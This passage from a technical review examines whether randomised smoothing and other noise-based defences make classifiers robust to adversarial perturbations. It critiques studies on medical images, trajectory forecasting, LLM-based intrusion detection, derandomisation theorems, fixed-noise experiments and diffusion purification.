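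On CIFAR-10, a small ResNet-20 network of this kind was 60.4% accurate under PGD attack, 11.7 points higher than the best earlier method. Even a few noisy runs raised accuracy on both clean and attacked pictures, and more runs raised it further. The benefit therefore cannot be explained by a lower starting accuracy.

The benefit also depended on the base network. One network had trained against an especially strong version of PGD and was much less accurate than the others on both clean and attacked pictures. With smoothing, it became the most accurate under attack, though it was still somewhat less accurate on clean pictures.

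The figure of 60.4% needs caution because it was measured under PGD. The networks learned how much noise to inject, as in parametric noise injection, which lost its apparent advantage once an attack averaged over the noise. The researchers also designed an attack that averages gradients over several noisy runs, and compared it with PGD using equal computation. They warn that a model that averages its copies' probabilities is easier to attack than one that counts their votes, because a perturbation can raise the average probability of a wrong class without changing any copy's label.

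### A recent comparison on medical images

Most of these tests predate the attacks that are now standard. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces a defence called HyCAS and includes a more up-to-date comparison. HyCAS limits how quickly each layer's output can change with its input. It also uses random filters, and random masks that weaken some of the network's internal values.

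Dhar and colleagues compared it with ordinary adversarial training and two recent smoothing methods, ARS (adaptive randomised smoothing) and DRS (dual randomised smoothing), on four medical image datasets. Each table cell gives accuracy on clean images, then under AutoAttack with ℓ∞ budgets of 8 and 16 brightness levels.

| Images | Adversarial training | ARS | DRS | HyCAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
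| Chest X-rays | 89.1, 74.2, 64.1 | 84.8, 72.8, 62.8 | 83.9, 71.6, 61.9 | 89.5, 86.9, 74.4 |
| Tissue slides | 92.2, 76.3, 66.2 | 86.8, 74.6, 64.5 | 85.9, 73.5, 63.7 | 91.3, 88.2, 76.7 |
| Skin lesions | 75.2, 54.2, 44.2 | 69.8, 52.7, 42.8 | 68.9, 51.6, 41.8 | 74.6, 65.8, 53.1 |
| Retinas | 78.2, 58.3, 48.2 | 72.9, 57.6, 46.5 | 71.9, 56.5, 45.7 | 77.6, 71.8, 58.3 |

The two smoothing methods lose accuracy more slowly under attack than adversarial training does. Between clean images and the larger budget, they lose 22 to 27 points, while the adversarially trained networks lose 25 to 31. But the smoothed models are less accurate in every comparison. They have less accuracy to lose because they start 4 to 6 points lower on clean images, and they are still 1 to 3 points lower under attack. Results varied by about 3 or 4 points between training runs, so the differences under attack are too small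 to show that either approach is more robust. The difference on clean images is larger, with adversarial training more accurate.

HyCAS looks much better. It matches adversarial training on clean images to within a percentage point and is 9 to 14 points more accurate under attack. On CIFAR-10, Dhar and colleagues raised the attack's ℓ∞ budget from 0.01 to 0.08, or about 20 brightness levels, and HyCAS was still about 10 points ahead of its rivals at the largest budget. If these results hold, HyCAS is a clear case of a randomised model that loses accuracy more slowly under attack without being less accurate on clean images.

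There are reasons to doubt these results. Dhar and colleagues hold the internal noise fixed while they compute each perturbation, and they argue that this keeps the gradients informative, so gradient masking is unlikely. That argument works only if the model classifies the image with the same noise. They also describe drawing fresh noise for each test image, so it is unclear whether the model uses the same noise as the attack. If it does not, each perturbation targets a single draw of the noise, and an attack that averages over many draws could do much better. Dhar and colleagues note that such attacks have often defeated randomised defences without certificates.

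HyCAS also has exactly the same accuracy under PGD as under APGD, a stronger version that adjusts its own step size, on all four datasets and at both perturbation budgets. The adversarially trained networks lost 1.5 to 3.6 points more under APGD than under PGD. Either APGD was no more effective than PGD against HyCAS, or the tables repeat one set of results for both attacks.

Dhar and colleagues also seem to list the older ImageNet results for plain smoothing at half their true radius, which exaggerates HyCAS's advantage. With σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy at a radius of 0.5, but Dhar and colleagues give 48.7% at 0.25 and zero at 0.5. With σ = 0.5, Cohen and colleagues certified 37% at 1.0, but Dhar and colleagues give 36.8% at 0.5. The CIFAR-10 figures for plain smoothing are close to the original ones.

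Those certified figures for CIFAR-10 also include two deterministic designs, LOT and SLL, which limit how fast the network's output can change as its input changes. At a radius of 0.5, they certified 46 to 50% of pictures, against 41 to 43% for plain smoothing, and their clean accuracy was also higher. ARS certified slightly more, at 50 to 51%. A network designed to be smooth can therefore get much of the same protection without averaging over noise.

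Dhar and colleagues also built HyCAS up from plain smoothing one part at a time, measuring accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 8 levels. Accuracy rose from 57.5% to 70.1%. Limiting the rate of change of the filters added 3.7 points, random filters 3.6, removing fine detail from the images 1.9, and random masks 3.4. The two random parts therefore account for 7.0 of the 12.6 points gained. These results do not show that the randomness has to be fresh, because each step also changes the network's design and no version in the series reuses its noise.

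### Predicting the paths of road users

Smoothing also works for models that predict numbers instead of labels, by averaging their outputs over noisy inputs. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, applied it to models that forecast where another vehicle will go next. A self-driving car needs these forecasts to plan its own route. The attacker drives the other vehicle and slightly alters its recent movements to make the forecast wrong.

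The attack applies projected gradient descent to the vehicle's control inputs, such as acceleration, so that a real vehicle could still drive the altered path. The objective is to maximise the average distance between the predicted and true positions. Schumann and colleagues set the perturbation limit at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 metre.

Their defence averages the forecasts for 20 noisy copies of the vehicle's past movements. Position smoothing adds the noise directly to the recorded positions, while control smoothing adds it to the control inputs, which avoids impossible movements such as sudden sharp turns. The noise level σ was 0.25, 0.5 or 1 metre, with control noise scaled to cause roughly the same displacement.

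The tests used two forecasting models, Trajectron++ and ADAPT, and two data sets. L-GAP comes from a driving simulator in which a vehicle turns left across oncoming traffic, and rounD contains recordings from German roundabouts. The table gives the average error of Trajectron++ on L-GAP, in metres, at each perturbation limit.

| Smoothing | No attack | 0.25 m | 0.5 m | 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
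| None | 0.473 | 0.663 | 0.844 | 2.057 |
| Position, σ = 0.25 | 0.471 | 0.637 | 0.833 | 2.020 |
| Control, σ = 0.25 | 0.637 | 0.749 | 0.762 | 2.563 |
| Control, σ = 1 | 1.237 | 1.232 | 1.323 | 2.331 |

Light position smoothing improves the forecast at every limit, but by less than 4 centimetres. At the 1-metre limit, the error is still more than four times the error without an attack.

With heavy control smoothing, forecast error rises by only 9 centimetres as the attack limit increases from zero to 0.5 metres, while the unsmoothed model's error rises by 37 centimetres. But the smoothed model's error starts at 1.237 metres, 2.6 times the unsmoothed model's, and is higher at every limit in the table. Even without an attack, the smoothed model is less accurate than the unsmoothed model under a 0.5-metre attack.

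Smoothing works much better for ADAPT on the same data. Without smoothing, ADAPT's error rises from 1.169 metres to 2.952 at the 1-metre limit. With light control smoothing, it rises only from 1.164 to 1.428, so the final error is less than half the unsmoothed one. The network is the same in both cases, so the improvement does not come from training or from a higher starting error.

The slower loss of accuracy may come partly from a weak attack. Under light control smoothing, ADAPT's error falls from 1.558 metres to 1.428 as the limit on the perturbation rises from 0.5 to 1 metre. An attacker with a larger limit can still use any smaller perturbation, so the error under the best attack should not fall. With heavy position smoothing, the attack even improved the forecasts, as ADAPT's error is 6.576 metres without an attack and 5.716 under the largest one. Schumann and colleagues do not report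 averaging the attack over the noise, and these results suggest that the attack often missed the perturbations that would hurt a smoothed model most.

On the roundabout data, Schumann and colleagues also trained some models with the same kind of noise. The table shows the errors of Trajectron++ in metres, with σ = 0.25 wherever there is noise.

| Use of noise | No attack | 0.25 m | 0.5 m | 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
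| None | 0.116 | 4.989 | 5.562 | 6.335 |
| Position, at inference only | 0.341 | 1.405 | 1.610 | 2.708 |
| Position, in training and at inference | 0.300 | 1.171 | 1.251 | 1.724 |
| Control, at inference only | 0.533 | 2.822 | 3.025 | 4.880 |
| Control, in training and at inference | 0.376 | 0.487 | 0.538 | 1.104 |

The smallest attack multiplies the unsmoothed model's error by 43. Averaging at inference, without retraining, cuts that error by 72% with position noise and by 43% with control noise. Training with noise adds little to position smoothing but cuts the remaining error of control smoothing by 83%. Every noise-trained model also averages its forecasts, so the table does not show how much of that 83% reduction would remain without averaging.

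Schumann and colleagues conclude that smoothing reduces accuracy at most marginally when there is no attack. With the right kind of noise, that holds for three of their four combinations of model and data set. In the fourth, the error without an attack rose from 12 centimetres to at least 30. Whether that increase is acceptable depends on how often attacks occur.

For ADAPT on the roundabout data, light control smoothing at inference lowered the error at every attack limit. As the limit increased, the error rose from 0.494 to 0.569 metres with smoothing and from 0.537 to 0.747 metres without it. Training with the same noise made the error rise less, from 0.647 to 0.685 metres, but the error was higher at every limit than with smoothing only at inference. With σ = 1 in training and at inference, the attack had almost no effect on the error, which was 1.92 metres both without an attack and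 at the largest limit. This was more than twice the unsmoothed model's error at every limit.

### Detecting network intrusions

In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, Li (2026) smoothed two language models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B, that classify descriptions of network traffic as normal or as a type of attack. An intruder can control some features of the traffic, such as packet sizes and port numbers, but not others, such as how many bytes a server sends back. Li therefore added noise only to the features an intruder can control.

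Li tested the vote against transferred perturbations by running PGD on a set of decision trees and then giving the altered traffic to the language models. The table shows the share of correct classifications that the perturbations made wrong, with and without a vote over 20 noisy copies. Perturbation budgets are ℓ∞ limits on the rescaled features.

| Data set | Budget | Without the vote | With the vote |
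|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 0.05 | 16.0% | 8.6% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 0.15 | 19.1% | 8.6% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.05 | 4.0% | 1.6% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.15 | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Li reports an average reduction of 7.5 points on CIC-IDS-2018 and 3.6 on HIKARI-2021, although the individual CIC-IDS-2018 results average about 9. With the vote, tripling the budget did not help the attacker.

These attacks are weak, however. In earlier work that Li cites, perturbations of the same controllable features fooled language models more than 60% of the time on several data sets, whereas the transferred perturbations succeeded less than 20% of the time even without the vote. On HIKARI-2021, the larger budget produced fewer successes against the vote than the smaller one, which also suggests that the perturbations were poorly suited to attacking the vote. Li presents the test only as a check that the results are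 consistent with the certificates. An attacker who had access to the smoothed model or could query it repeatedly might do much better.

The study's clearest evidence is about training. Li certified models trained only on clean traffic and models trained on both clean traffic and noisy copies of it, using the same vote for both. The table gives certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.05, with σ = 0.25.

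| Data set and model | Clean training | Noise-augmented training |
|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018, LLaMA3-8B | 20.6% | 76% |
| CIC-IDS-2018, Qwen3-8B | 14.4% | 68% |
| HIKARI-2021, LLaMA3-8B | 33.3% | 82% |
| HIKARI-2021, Qwen3-8B | 56.7% | 100% |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time on CIC-IDS-2018 and 33% on HIKARI-2021, so the vote was no more accurate than guessing for three of the four clean-trained models. The best number of noisy copies of each training example also varied. On a third data set, RT-IoT2022, going from two copies to four raised certified accuracy from 4% to 76% for one model and from 10% to 69% for the other. The same change lowered LLaMA3-8B's certified accuracy on CIC-IDS-2018 from 76% to 61%.

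Li describes the decline in certified accuracy with radius as graceful. For LLaMA3-8B on CIC-IDS-2018, certified accuracy stays above 60% up to a radius of 0.30, then drops sharply near 0.46. That drop occurs only because 200 noisy copies can certify a radius of at most about 0.45 at this noise level.

### Separating the possible causes

An experiment could separate the effect of training with noise from the effect of voting by comparing four versions of one network, trained with or without noise and used with or without a vote. Researchers would attack each version at several perturbation sizes, using a method that averages over the noise. The table shows how close existing comparisons come to this design.

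| Study | Does it isolate the vote? | Does it isolate noise-augmented training? | Does the attack average over the noise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, against an undefended network | No | No | Not needed, as it uses certificates |
| Salman and colleagues | No | No, but it isolates adversarial training | Yes |
| *Smoothed Inference* | Yes | No | In some tests |
| Schumann and colleagues | Yes | Only for models that also average | Not reported |
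| Li | Apparently, in the transfer test | Only for models that also vote | No, perturbations come from another model |
| Dhar and colleagues, on medical images | No | No | No, the noise stays fixed during each attack |

Voting or averaging clearly helps on its own. It more than halved ADAPT's error under the largest simulator attack without retraining, and it raised the accuracy of networks that were already adversarially trained. How much it helps is less certain, because the tests that isolate its effect mostly use attacks that may be too weak against a smoothed model.

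The studies mostly don't measure the effect of noise-augmented training without a vote. That effect could be large, since Delattre and colleagues found that such training made networks much smoother even before any vote.

A lower starting accuracy is the easiest cause of a flatter curve to rule out, because doing so only requires comparing accuracy or error at each attack budget instead of the slope. In this comparison, heavy control smoothing of Trajectron++ on L-GAP and both smoothing methods on medical images show no advantage, despite their flatter curves. Light control smoothing of ADAPT does show an advantage, as do the smoothed versions of adversarially trained networks.

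Weak attacks are harder to rule out. A certificate rules them out completely, but only within its radius. Salman and colleagues come closest to ruling them out beyond that radius, because they designed their attack for the vote and increased the number of noisy copies until adding more made no difference. In the trajectory and intrusion studies, errors fall as the budget rises, which is evidence that the attacks are missing perturbations that would cause errors.

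How smoothed models compare with deterministic adversarial training depends on what they are built from. On medical images, ARS and DRS did no better than adversarial training under attack and were less accurate without one. The attacks may have been too weak against smoothing, so a better one could widen the gap but not close it. Stronger results come from combining the two methods, either by adding a vote to an adversarially trained network or by training the base classifier on attacks against the vote. Salman and colleagues found that the second approach gave noticeably higher certified accuracy at every radius than using a base classifier from ordinary adversarial training.

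## Whether the randomness can be removed without loss

If averaging protects a classifier, a defender should be able to fix the noise in advance and lose almost nothing, whereas fixing it should make the classifier easier to attack if the protection comes from unpredictability. For tasks with two classes, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues settle part of this question by proving how to turn any randomised classifier into a deterministic one whose adversarial risk is no higher.

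### A random answer is a random threshold

A randomised classifier with two labels, positive and negative, answers "positive" on input x with some probability q(x). For any number τ between 0 and 1, the deterministic threshold classifier h_τ answers "positive" when q(x) is greater than τ and "negative" otherwise.

A randomised classifier with two labels answers "positive" on input x with some probability q(x). Its threshold classifier h_τ answers "positive" whenever q(x) is greater than τ. If τ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, it falls below q(x) with probability q(x), so h_τ answers "positive" exactly as often as the original classifier. The randomised classifier therefore behaves like a random choice among its threshold classifiers.

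On a single input under attack, the randomised classifier's loss equals the fraction of threshold classifiers that fail. If the true label is negative, the attacker raises q as far as the budget allows, say to 0.4, and the randomised classifier has a loss of 0.4. The same perturbation fools every threshold classifier with τ below 0.4, and no allowed perturbation fools the rest, so 40% of the thresholds fail. If the true label is positive, the attacker lowers q as far as possible, say to 0.7. The randomised classifier then has a loss of 0.3, and the thresholds from 0.7 upwards fail, which is 30% of them.

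On each input, the randomised classifier's loss equals the average loss of its threshold classifiers. Averaging over the data gives

R(h) = ∫₀¹ R(h_τ) dτ

At least one threshold classifier must do at least as well as this average. The average equals R(h) for Gaussian noise and for mixtures of finitely many models. For randomised classifiers in general, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that R(h) is at least as large as the average, so some threshold classifier still does at least as well as h.

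If the positive and negative inputs above are equally common and make up all the data, the randomised classifier's risk is (0.3 + 0.4)/2 = 0.35.

| Threshold τ | Positive input | Negative input | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.4 | right | wrong | 1/2 |
| from 0.4 up to 0.7 | right | right | 0 |
| 0.7 or more | wrong | right | 1/2 |

The average error rate over thresholds is 0.4 × 1/2 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 1/2, which is also 0.35. Any threshold in the middle range produces no errors.

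Hiding the threshold τ from the attacker does not help the defender, because a larger increase in q fools every threshold classifier that a smaller increase would. The attacker never has to choose which classifiers to fool, so the matching penny gap among threshold classifiers is zero.

### The best threshold is not always one half

The proof does not provide the threshold, and a majority vote can be worse than a single random answer. If the attacker can lower q to 0.45 on the positive input and raise it to 0.3 on the negative one, the randomised classifier's risk is 0.425. The majority vote (τ = 1/2) gets the positive input wrong, so its risk is 0.5, while a threshold of 0.4 gets both inputs right.

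The best threshold can also change with the perturbation budget. The table gives the adversarial risk for the earlier linear classifier with σ = 0.5 and one input of each class at a distance of 0.5 from the boundary.

| Budget | One noisy copy | Vote, τ = 0.5 | Vote, τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 31% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 69% | 100% | 50% |

No single threshold does as well as the randomised classifier at both budgets, but all three classifiers have the same average risk over the two budgets, 50%. That tie comes from the symmetry of the example, and the theorem does not guarantee it for particular thresholds. The theorem's equality does hold at every budget, though, so it also holds for any weighted average over budgets. With two classes, randomness can therefore change how accuracy varies with the budget, but however a defender weights the budgets, some threshold has an average risk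 no higher than the randomised classifier's.

### What the deterministic version looks like

When the randomness is noise added to the input, q(x) is the share of noisy copies that the base classifier labels positive. The threshold classifier is then a generalised smoothed classifier, and τ = 1/2 gives the ordinary one. The smoothing bound still applies. An input labelled positive has a certified radius of

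σ ( Φ⁻¹(q) − Φ⁻¹(τ) )

so a lower threshold makes positive labels harder to overturn and negative ones easier.

For a mixture of models, q(x) is the total weight of the models that classify x as positive, and the threshold classifier is a weighted vote. With M equally weighted models, there are only M different votes, ranging from one that requires a single positive output to one that requires all M. Unequal weights allow up to 2^M different votes.

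The earlier example with four points and two straight lines illustrates the theorem. An even mixture of the two linear models had a risk of 1/4. One possible vote, which answers "positive" if either model does, fails at all three negative points and has a risk of 1/2. The other, which answers "positive" only if both models do, has a risk of 0. The mixture's risk is the average of these two risks.

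### Where the theorem stops

The proof relies on a single number, q, that the attacker wants to push up or down. With three or more classes, the attacker may have to choose which wrong label to aim for, and Gnecco Heredia and colleagues have shown that randomisation can then reduce even the lowest achievable risk.

The attacker must also have a fixed budget and face no penalty for using it. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) studies people who alter their own data to get a better decision, for example from a lender, and shows that the best randomised classifier can have a lower risk than the best deterministic one. Pinot and colleagues similarly needed a penalty on the attacker to prove that mixing helps.

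The theorem is also limited in practice because its deterministic classifier is a vote, which may lie outside the family of models the defender started with. The vote that solved the four-point example is not a linear classifier, and a vote among five networks is larger than any one of them. A mixture of small networks could therefore be more robust than any single small network without contradicting the theorem.

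### Families in which mixing never helps

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give a condition under which no mixture of finitely many two-class models from a family has a lower adversarial risk than the family can reach without mixing. The condition holds if, for any two models in the family, the family also contains a model that answers "positive" exactly on the union of their positive regions and another that does so exactly on the intersection.

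For example, if three equally weighted models vote and a positive result needs two positive answers, the result is positive wherever models 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3 both answer "positive". This region is a union of intersections of the models' positive regions, so it belongs to the family. The same argument works for any weighted vote, because an extra positive answer can never turn the result negative. By the binary theorem, some weighted vote is at least as robust as the mixture, and that vote is already in the family.

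The family of all possible classifiers meets the condition. A family of nested regions with parallel boundaries also meets it, because the union of any two is the larger region and their intersection is the smaller. Straight-line classifiers do not, because the region that two of them both label positive is usually a wedge. Networks of a fixed size probably don't meet it either, because combining two of them generally requires a larger network.

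The result also limits how different the best models can be. If two deterministic classifiers both had the lowest possible risk but different weaknesses on a noticeable share of inputs, mixing them would lower the risk further. The theorem rules this out when there are two classes and no restriction on the family of classifiers. The differences that make mixtures useful are therefore a sign that the individual models are not as robust as a classifier could be.

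### A robust classifier that training does not find

A good deterministic classifier does not help a defender whose training method fails to find it. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2025) studies a clear example of this problem. The task is to match the accuracy of the best flat boundary on data that may contain wrong labels. A flat boundary is robust on the bell-shaped data the paper considers, because the share of inputs within distance r of it is proportional to r.

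The fastest known method returns a polynomial rather than a flat boundary and labels each input by the polynomial's sign. Such a classifier can be accurate but very fragile. One example is the sign of the product of 100 independent, normally distributed values. The label flips whenever one value crosses zero, so changing a single value by 0.01 can flip it on about 55% of inputs.

Lange and Vasilyan repair such polynomials by smoothing them. Their algorithm first constrains the polynomial so that random noise rarely changes its label. It then randomly perturbs each input and changes the input's label if too many of the perturbed copies receive a different one. The method depends on this averaging, but it does not need fresh randomness for each input. All inputs share the same random seed, so the finished classifier is deterministic.

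Ordinary or adversarial training produces a single neural network, and nothing guarantees that it will be as robust as a vote over noisy copies of the input or over several networks. A defender who already has a randomised classifier can turn it into a vote without further training, but still has to choose what share of the votes a class needs to win. That choice depends on how far an attacker can raise or lower the share, which is as hard to measure as robustness itself.

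### Drawing the seeds once

A simpler way to remove the randomness works for any randomised classifier. In *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) draw t random seeds once, run the classifier on every input with each seed, and return the majority answer.

Their theorem assumes that the attacker has a finite number N of perturbed versions of each input to choose from, which is true of digital images. It also needs the randomised classifier to be clearly better than a coin toss on most inputs, even under attack. Choose a margin γ between 0 and 1/2 and a small failure probability β. If the number of seeds is

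t = (100/γ²) · log(N/β)

then with probability at least 1 − β, the fixed vote's adversarial risk is at most β plus the share of inputs on which the attacker can raise the error probability to 1/2 − γ or more.

On one perturbed image where the error probability is below 1/2 − γ, the chance that most of the seeds give a wrong answer shrinks exponentially as t grows. The vote has to be right on all N perturbed versions at once, so the proof adds up N of these chances, which is why t depends on the logarithm of N. Because the guarantee covers every perturbation an attacker could choose, it holds even if the attacker knows the seeds.

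Fixing the seeds can raise the adversarial risk substantially. If the randomised classifier has an adversarial risk of R, the share of inputs in the bound can be as large as 2R/(1 − 2γ). With R = 10% and γ = 0.1, the theorem's bound on the fixed vote's risk is about 25%. An increase this large requires many inputs on which the attacked classifier is right about half the time. If it is nearly always right or nearly always wrong on each input, fixing the seeds adds almost nothing to the risk.

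The number of seeds required is also impractically large for images. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8 brightness levels, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, so N can be as large as 17^3072, which has a natural logarithm of about 8,700. With γ = 0.1 and β = 1%, the formula gives about 87 million seeds. A standard inequality for averages of independent draws reduces this to about 440,000, still thousands of times the 100 copies that Cohen and colleagues used to label an image.

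Lange and Vasilyan prove a version for an unlimited number of perturbations, but only for polynomials. Using one seed for all inputs multiplies the number of noisy copies they need by a factor that grows like the number of input values raised to a power that depends on the polynomial's degree. If they draw new noise for each input, they need neither the extra copies nor the restriction to polynomials.

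Ahmadi and colleagues also tested fixed randomness on CIFAR-10, using a 2023 defence that fills three-quarters of the filters in a network's first layer with random numbers. The original defence draws new random filters for every query. They instead chose 11 sets of filters in advance, trained a separate ResNet-18 with each, and took a majority vote. Attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 brightness levels.

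| Test | Vote over 11 networks with fixed filters | Vote over 30 fresh draws |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.0% | 85.8% |
| One-step attack | 66.0% | 64.5% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 63.0% | 62.5% |
| AutoAttack | 67.0% | 65.9% |

Fixing the filters did no harm in any of these tests. The small gains may come from training 11 networks instead of one, which the theorem does not cover. The attacks also look weak. AutoAttack is normally stronger than plain PGD, yet both models were more accurate under it than under PGD or even the one-step attack. The table supports the claim that the two versions behave alike under the same attacks, but it is little evidence of how robust either one is.

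### Fixed noise under attack

Lucas and colleagues compared fresh and fixed noise in smoothing more directly. They built two smoothed classifiers from a CIFAR-10 network trained on noisy images. One drew fresh Gaussian noise for every query, while the other reset the random seed before each prediction, so it added the same noise samples to every image. They attacked both with PGD, varying the number of noisy copies in the vote.

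The two versions had different robust accuracy when the vote used very few copies, but the same from about five copies onwards. Lucas and colleagues conclude that the robustness comes from combining answers for several points around the input, not from the randomness of the noise.

Lucas and colleagues found the same with an energy-based defence from 2020. Its network both labels an image and scores how likely the image is to belong to the training distribution. The defence adds noise to the image, then repeatedly adjusts it to raise the score, which is meant to remove any adversarial perturbation. It can run this process several times in parallel and combine the results. Lucas and colleagues fixed the initial noise and compared this version with the original, using one, two and five parallel runs at four sizes of perturbation. The results were nearly identical, even with one run. Averaging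 cannot explain the single-run result, so they credit the deterministic clean-up step.

The matching penny formula applies to these comparisons if we treat the vote under each possible set of noise samples as a separate model. A classifier that draws fresh noise is then a random mixture of these models, and a fixed-noise classifier is one of them. The formula shows that fixing the noise raises the risk on average by exactly the average matching penny gap, for any number of classes. Lucas and colleagues tested particular fixed draws rather than the average over all of them, but their smoothing result suggests that the gap is close to zero once the vote uses about five copies, at least as measured with PGD.

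Some developers now prefer deterministic defences. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) protects a model against attackers who can see only its output scores. The random and deterministic versions of the defence behave similarly in practice, but the paper adopts the deterministic one because an attacker could query the random one with the same input until it gave two different outputs.

### Why known noise has no certificate

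The smoothing guarantee depends on the overlap between the noisy copies of an image and those of its perturbed version. The two full Gaussian distributions overlap heavily when the perturbation is small, but two finite sets of copies usually share no points. If the smoothed classifier uses 100 noise samples that the attacker knows, its base classifier could in principle be right on all 100 copies of the original image and wrong on all 100 copies of the perturbed one. The errors could lie in 100 regions so small that they hardly affect p, the probability on which the certificate is based.

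These specks do not matter when the noise is fresh, because new noisy copies of the image would almost certainly miss them. Lucas and colleagues explain that if the noise is fixed and the attacker knows it, the resulting labels are no longer a valid random sample of the labels around the image, so the certificate does not apply.

*Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) shows that rounding errors in a computer can also destroy the overlap. Voráček and Hein wrote a one-line base classifier that uses the rounding error in a noisy value to check whether it could have come from one particular pixel value. The standard procedure certified a radius of 1.26 around that pixel value, although the smoothed label changed at a distance of 0.82. To prevent this, they draw the noisy image directly from a distribution over whole brightness levels. Adding ordinary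 noise and then rounding would not be enough, because standard noise generators also make rounding errors. For a real CIFAR-10 network with σ = 0.25, the corrected procedure certified 60.0% of images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 60.2% for the standard one, so the flaw seems to have little effect on ordinary networks.

Reusing noise to compute certificates is safe. Voráček and Hein use one set of noise samples for the whole test set, which, with their method, cuts the time per ImageNet picture from 129 seconds to 8.7. Nobody chose the test pictures to suit the noise, so each estimate of p remains valid. The only change is that errors on different pictures are no longer independent. However, the resulting certificate applies to the exact vote over all possible noise, so it does not guarantee that a system using the same known samples will label a perturbed picture correctly.

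A carefully designed set of fixed samples can keep the full guarantee. Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness*, replace added noise with random splitting. For each pixel value, they cut the range from 0 to 1 at a random point and replace the value with the midpoint of the piece it falls in. A perturbation changes the result only if a cut falls between an old value and its new one. The chance of this is at most the total change to the image divided by 2λ, where the constant λ sets how widely the cuts spread.

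That limit holds even if the cuts for different pixels are not independent, so one random choice can determine all of them. An image file has only 256 levels per value, so with λ = 0.5 there are only 255 possible choices, and a defender can run them all and compute the vote exactly. The certificate then involves no sampling and no chance of failure, but it covers only the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the sizes of all the changes. Levine and Feizi certified substantially larger radii this way than earlier methods did. They note that earlier deterministic versions for norms like this either restricted the base classifier or took exponentially longer as the number of input values grew.

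Removing the sampling also removes the need to trust a random number generator. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, altered one in every 64 bits from a generator, which made smoothing's robustness estimates wrong by a factor of up to 81. The altered generator still passed NIST's standard tests of randomness.

### Whether a stronger attack would separate the two versions

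In principle, an attacker who knows the noise has an easier task because there are no random draws to average over. Lucas and colleagues note that this makes their result surprising, and they call for research on how much knowing the seed helps.

Equal accuracy under their attack may not show that the two versions are equally robust, because the attack may have been too weak against both. They used PGD as Cohen and colleagues had described it, not the stronger attack on the vote that Salman and colleagues designed. A better attack might lower both accuracies by the same amount, or it might lower the fixed version's further by exploiting its particular noise samples.

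If the decision boundary is flat, fixed noise only shifts it. When σ = 0.5, the shift is typically about 0.27 with five noisy copies and 0.06 with 100. It helps some inputs and harms others, but the best direction of attack stays the same. Networks with curved boundaries or scattered pockets of error give the attacker more ways to exploit the fixed noise. In a five-copy vote between two classes, the attacker needs only three copies to be misclassified and has 3,072 values to adjust. With 100 copies, one perturbation has to mislead about 50, which is probably much harder. However, 100 is far below the number of seeds that the theorem of Ahmadi and colleagues requires.

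A better test would attack the fixed version using the exact loss over its known copies, with many steps and restarts, and attack the fresh version using Salman and colleagues' method with at least 128 draws per step. It would also test the perturbations found against the fixed version on fresh noise. Until someone runs this test, the evidence favours averaging as the source of robustness in ordinary smoothing, but this conclusion does not extend to every defence that uses noise. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that fixing the noise in both the attack and the test cut a diffusion-based defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71.9% to 23.7%.

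## Diffusion purification as a test of what noise contributes

Diffusion purification adds noise to an image, removes the noise with a diffusion model and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. A diffusion model is a network trained to turn noise into realistic pictures, so researchers hope it will rebuild the image without the attacker's changes. Most systems purify each image once and return the resulting label, which makes them randomised classifiers rather than majority votes over many noisy copies. Purification is a good test of how much robustness depends on unpredictable noise, because researchers can fix the noise or reveal it to the attacker while leaving everything else unchanged.

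### Where the randomness enters

Nie and colleagues introduced the best-known version, DiffPure, in 2022. It first mixes the image x₀ with Gaussian noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The number ᾱ_t falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level t rises. Diffusion models for CIFAR-10 usually have 1,000 noise levels, and DiffPure adds noise up to level 100. The model then returns to level 0 in about 100 steps, estimating the noise in the picture at each step and subtracting a little of it.

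The reverse steps can be random too. A procedure called DDPM adds a little fresh noise after each subtraction, and DiffPure uses a similar procedure. Another procedure, DDIM, adds none, so its output depends only on the image and the noise from the forward step.

Purification needs some randomness to work. Zhang, Luo and Zhang (2023), in *Purify++*, point out that if the forward and reverse steps both follow the deterministic version of the equations, they restore the input exactly, including the attacker's changes. With a random forward step, their system was 90.5% accurate on attacked handwritten digits without any reverse noise, 93.4% with reverse noise at three-quarters of the usual strength, and 93.0% at full strength.

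Adding more noise masks more of the perturbation but also erases more of the picture. *NADD* (2026) calls the result purification error, in which the reverse process turns the noisy picture into one of a different class.

*How Do Diffusion Models Improve Adversarial Robustness?* (Liu and Wei, 2025) measured how far the noise moves CIFAR-10 pictures. An attacked picture was at an ℓ2 distance of about 1.1 from the clean one before the forward step and about 9 after it. A distance of 9 corresponds to noise of about 41 brightness levels per pixel value, while the attacker could change each value by at most 8.

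The smoothing bound also covers this system, because the diffusion model and the classifier together act as a base classifier for noisy images. But σ is only about 0.16 here, and a perturbation of length 1.1 is almost seven times that. Even if the system labelled 99.9% of noisy copies correctly, the bound would allow an attacker to reduce that share to less than 0.1%. Any robustness measured at this length must therefore come from the system doing much better than the worst case the bound allows, or from weak attacks.

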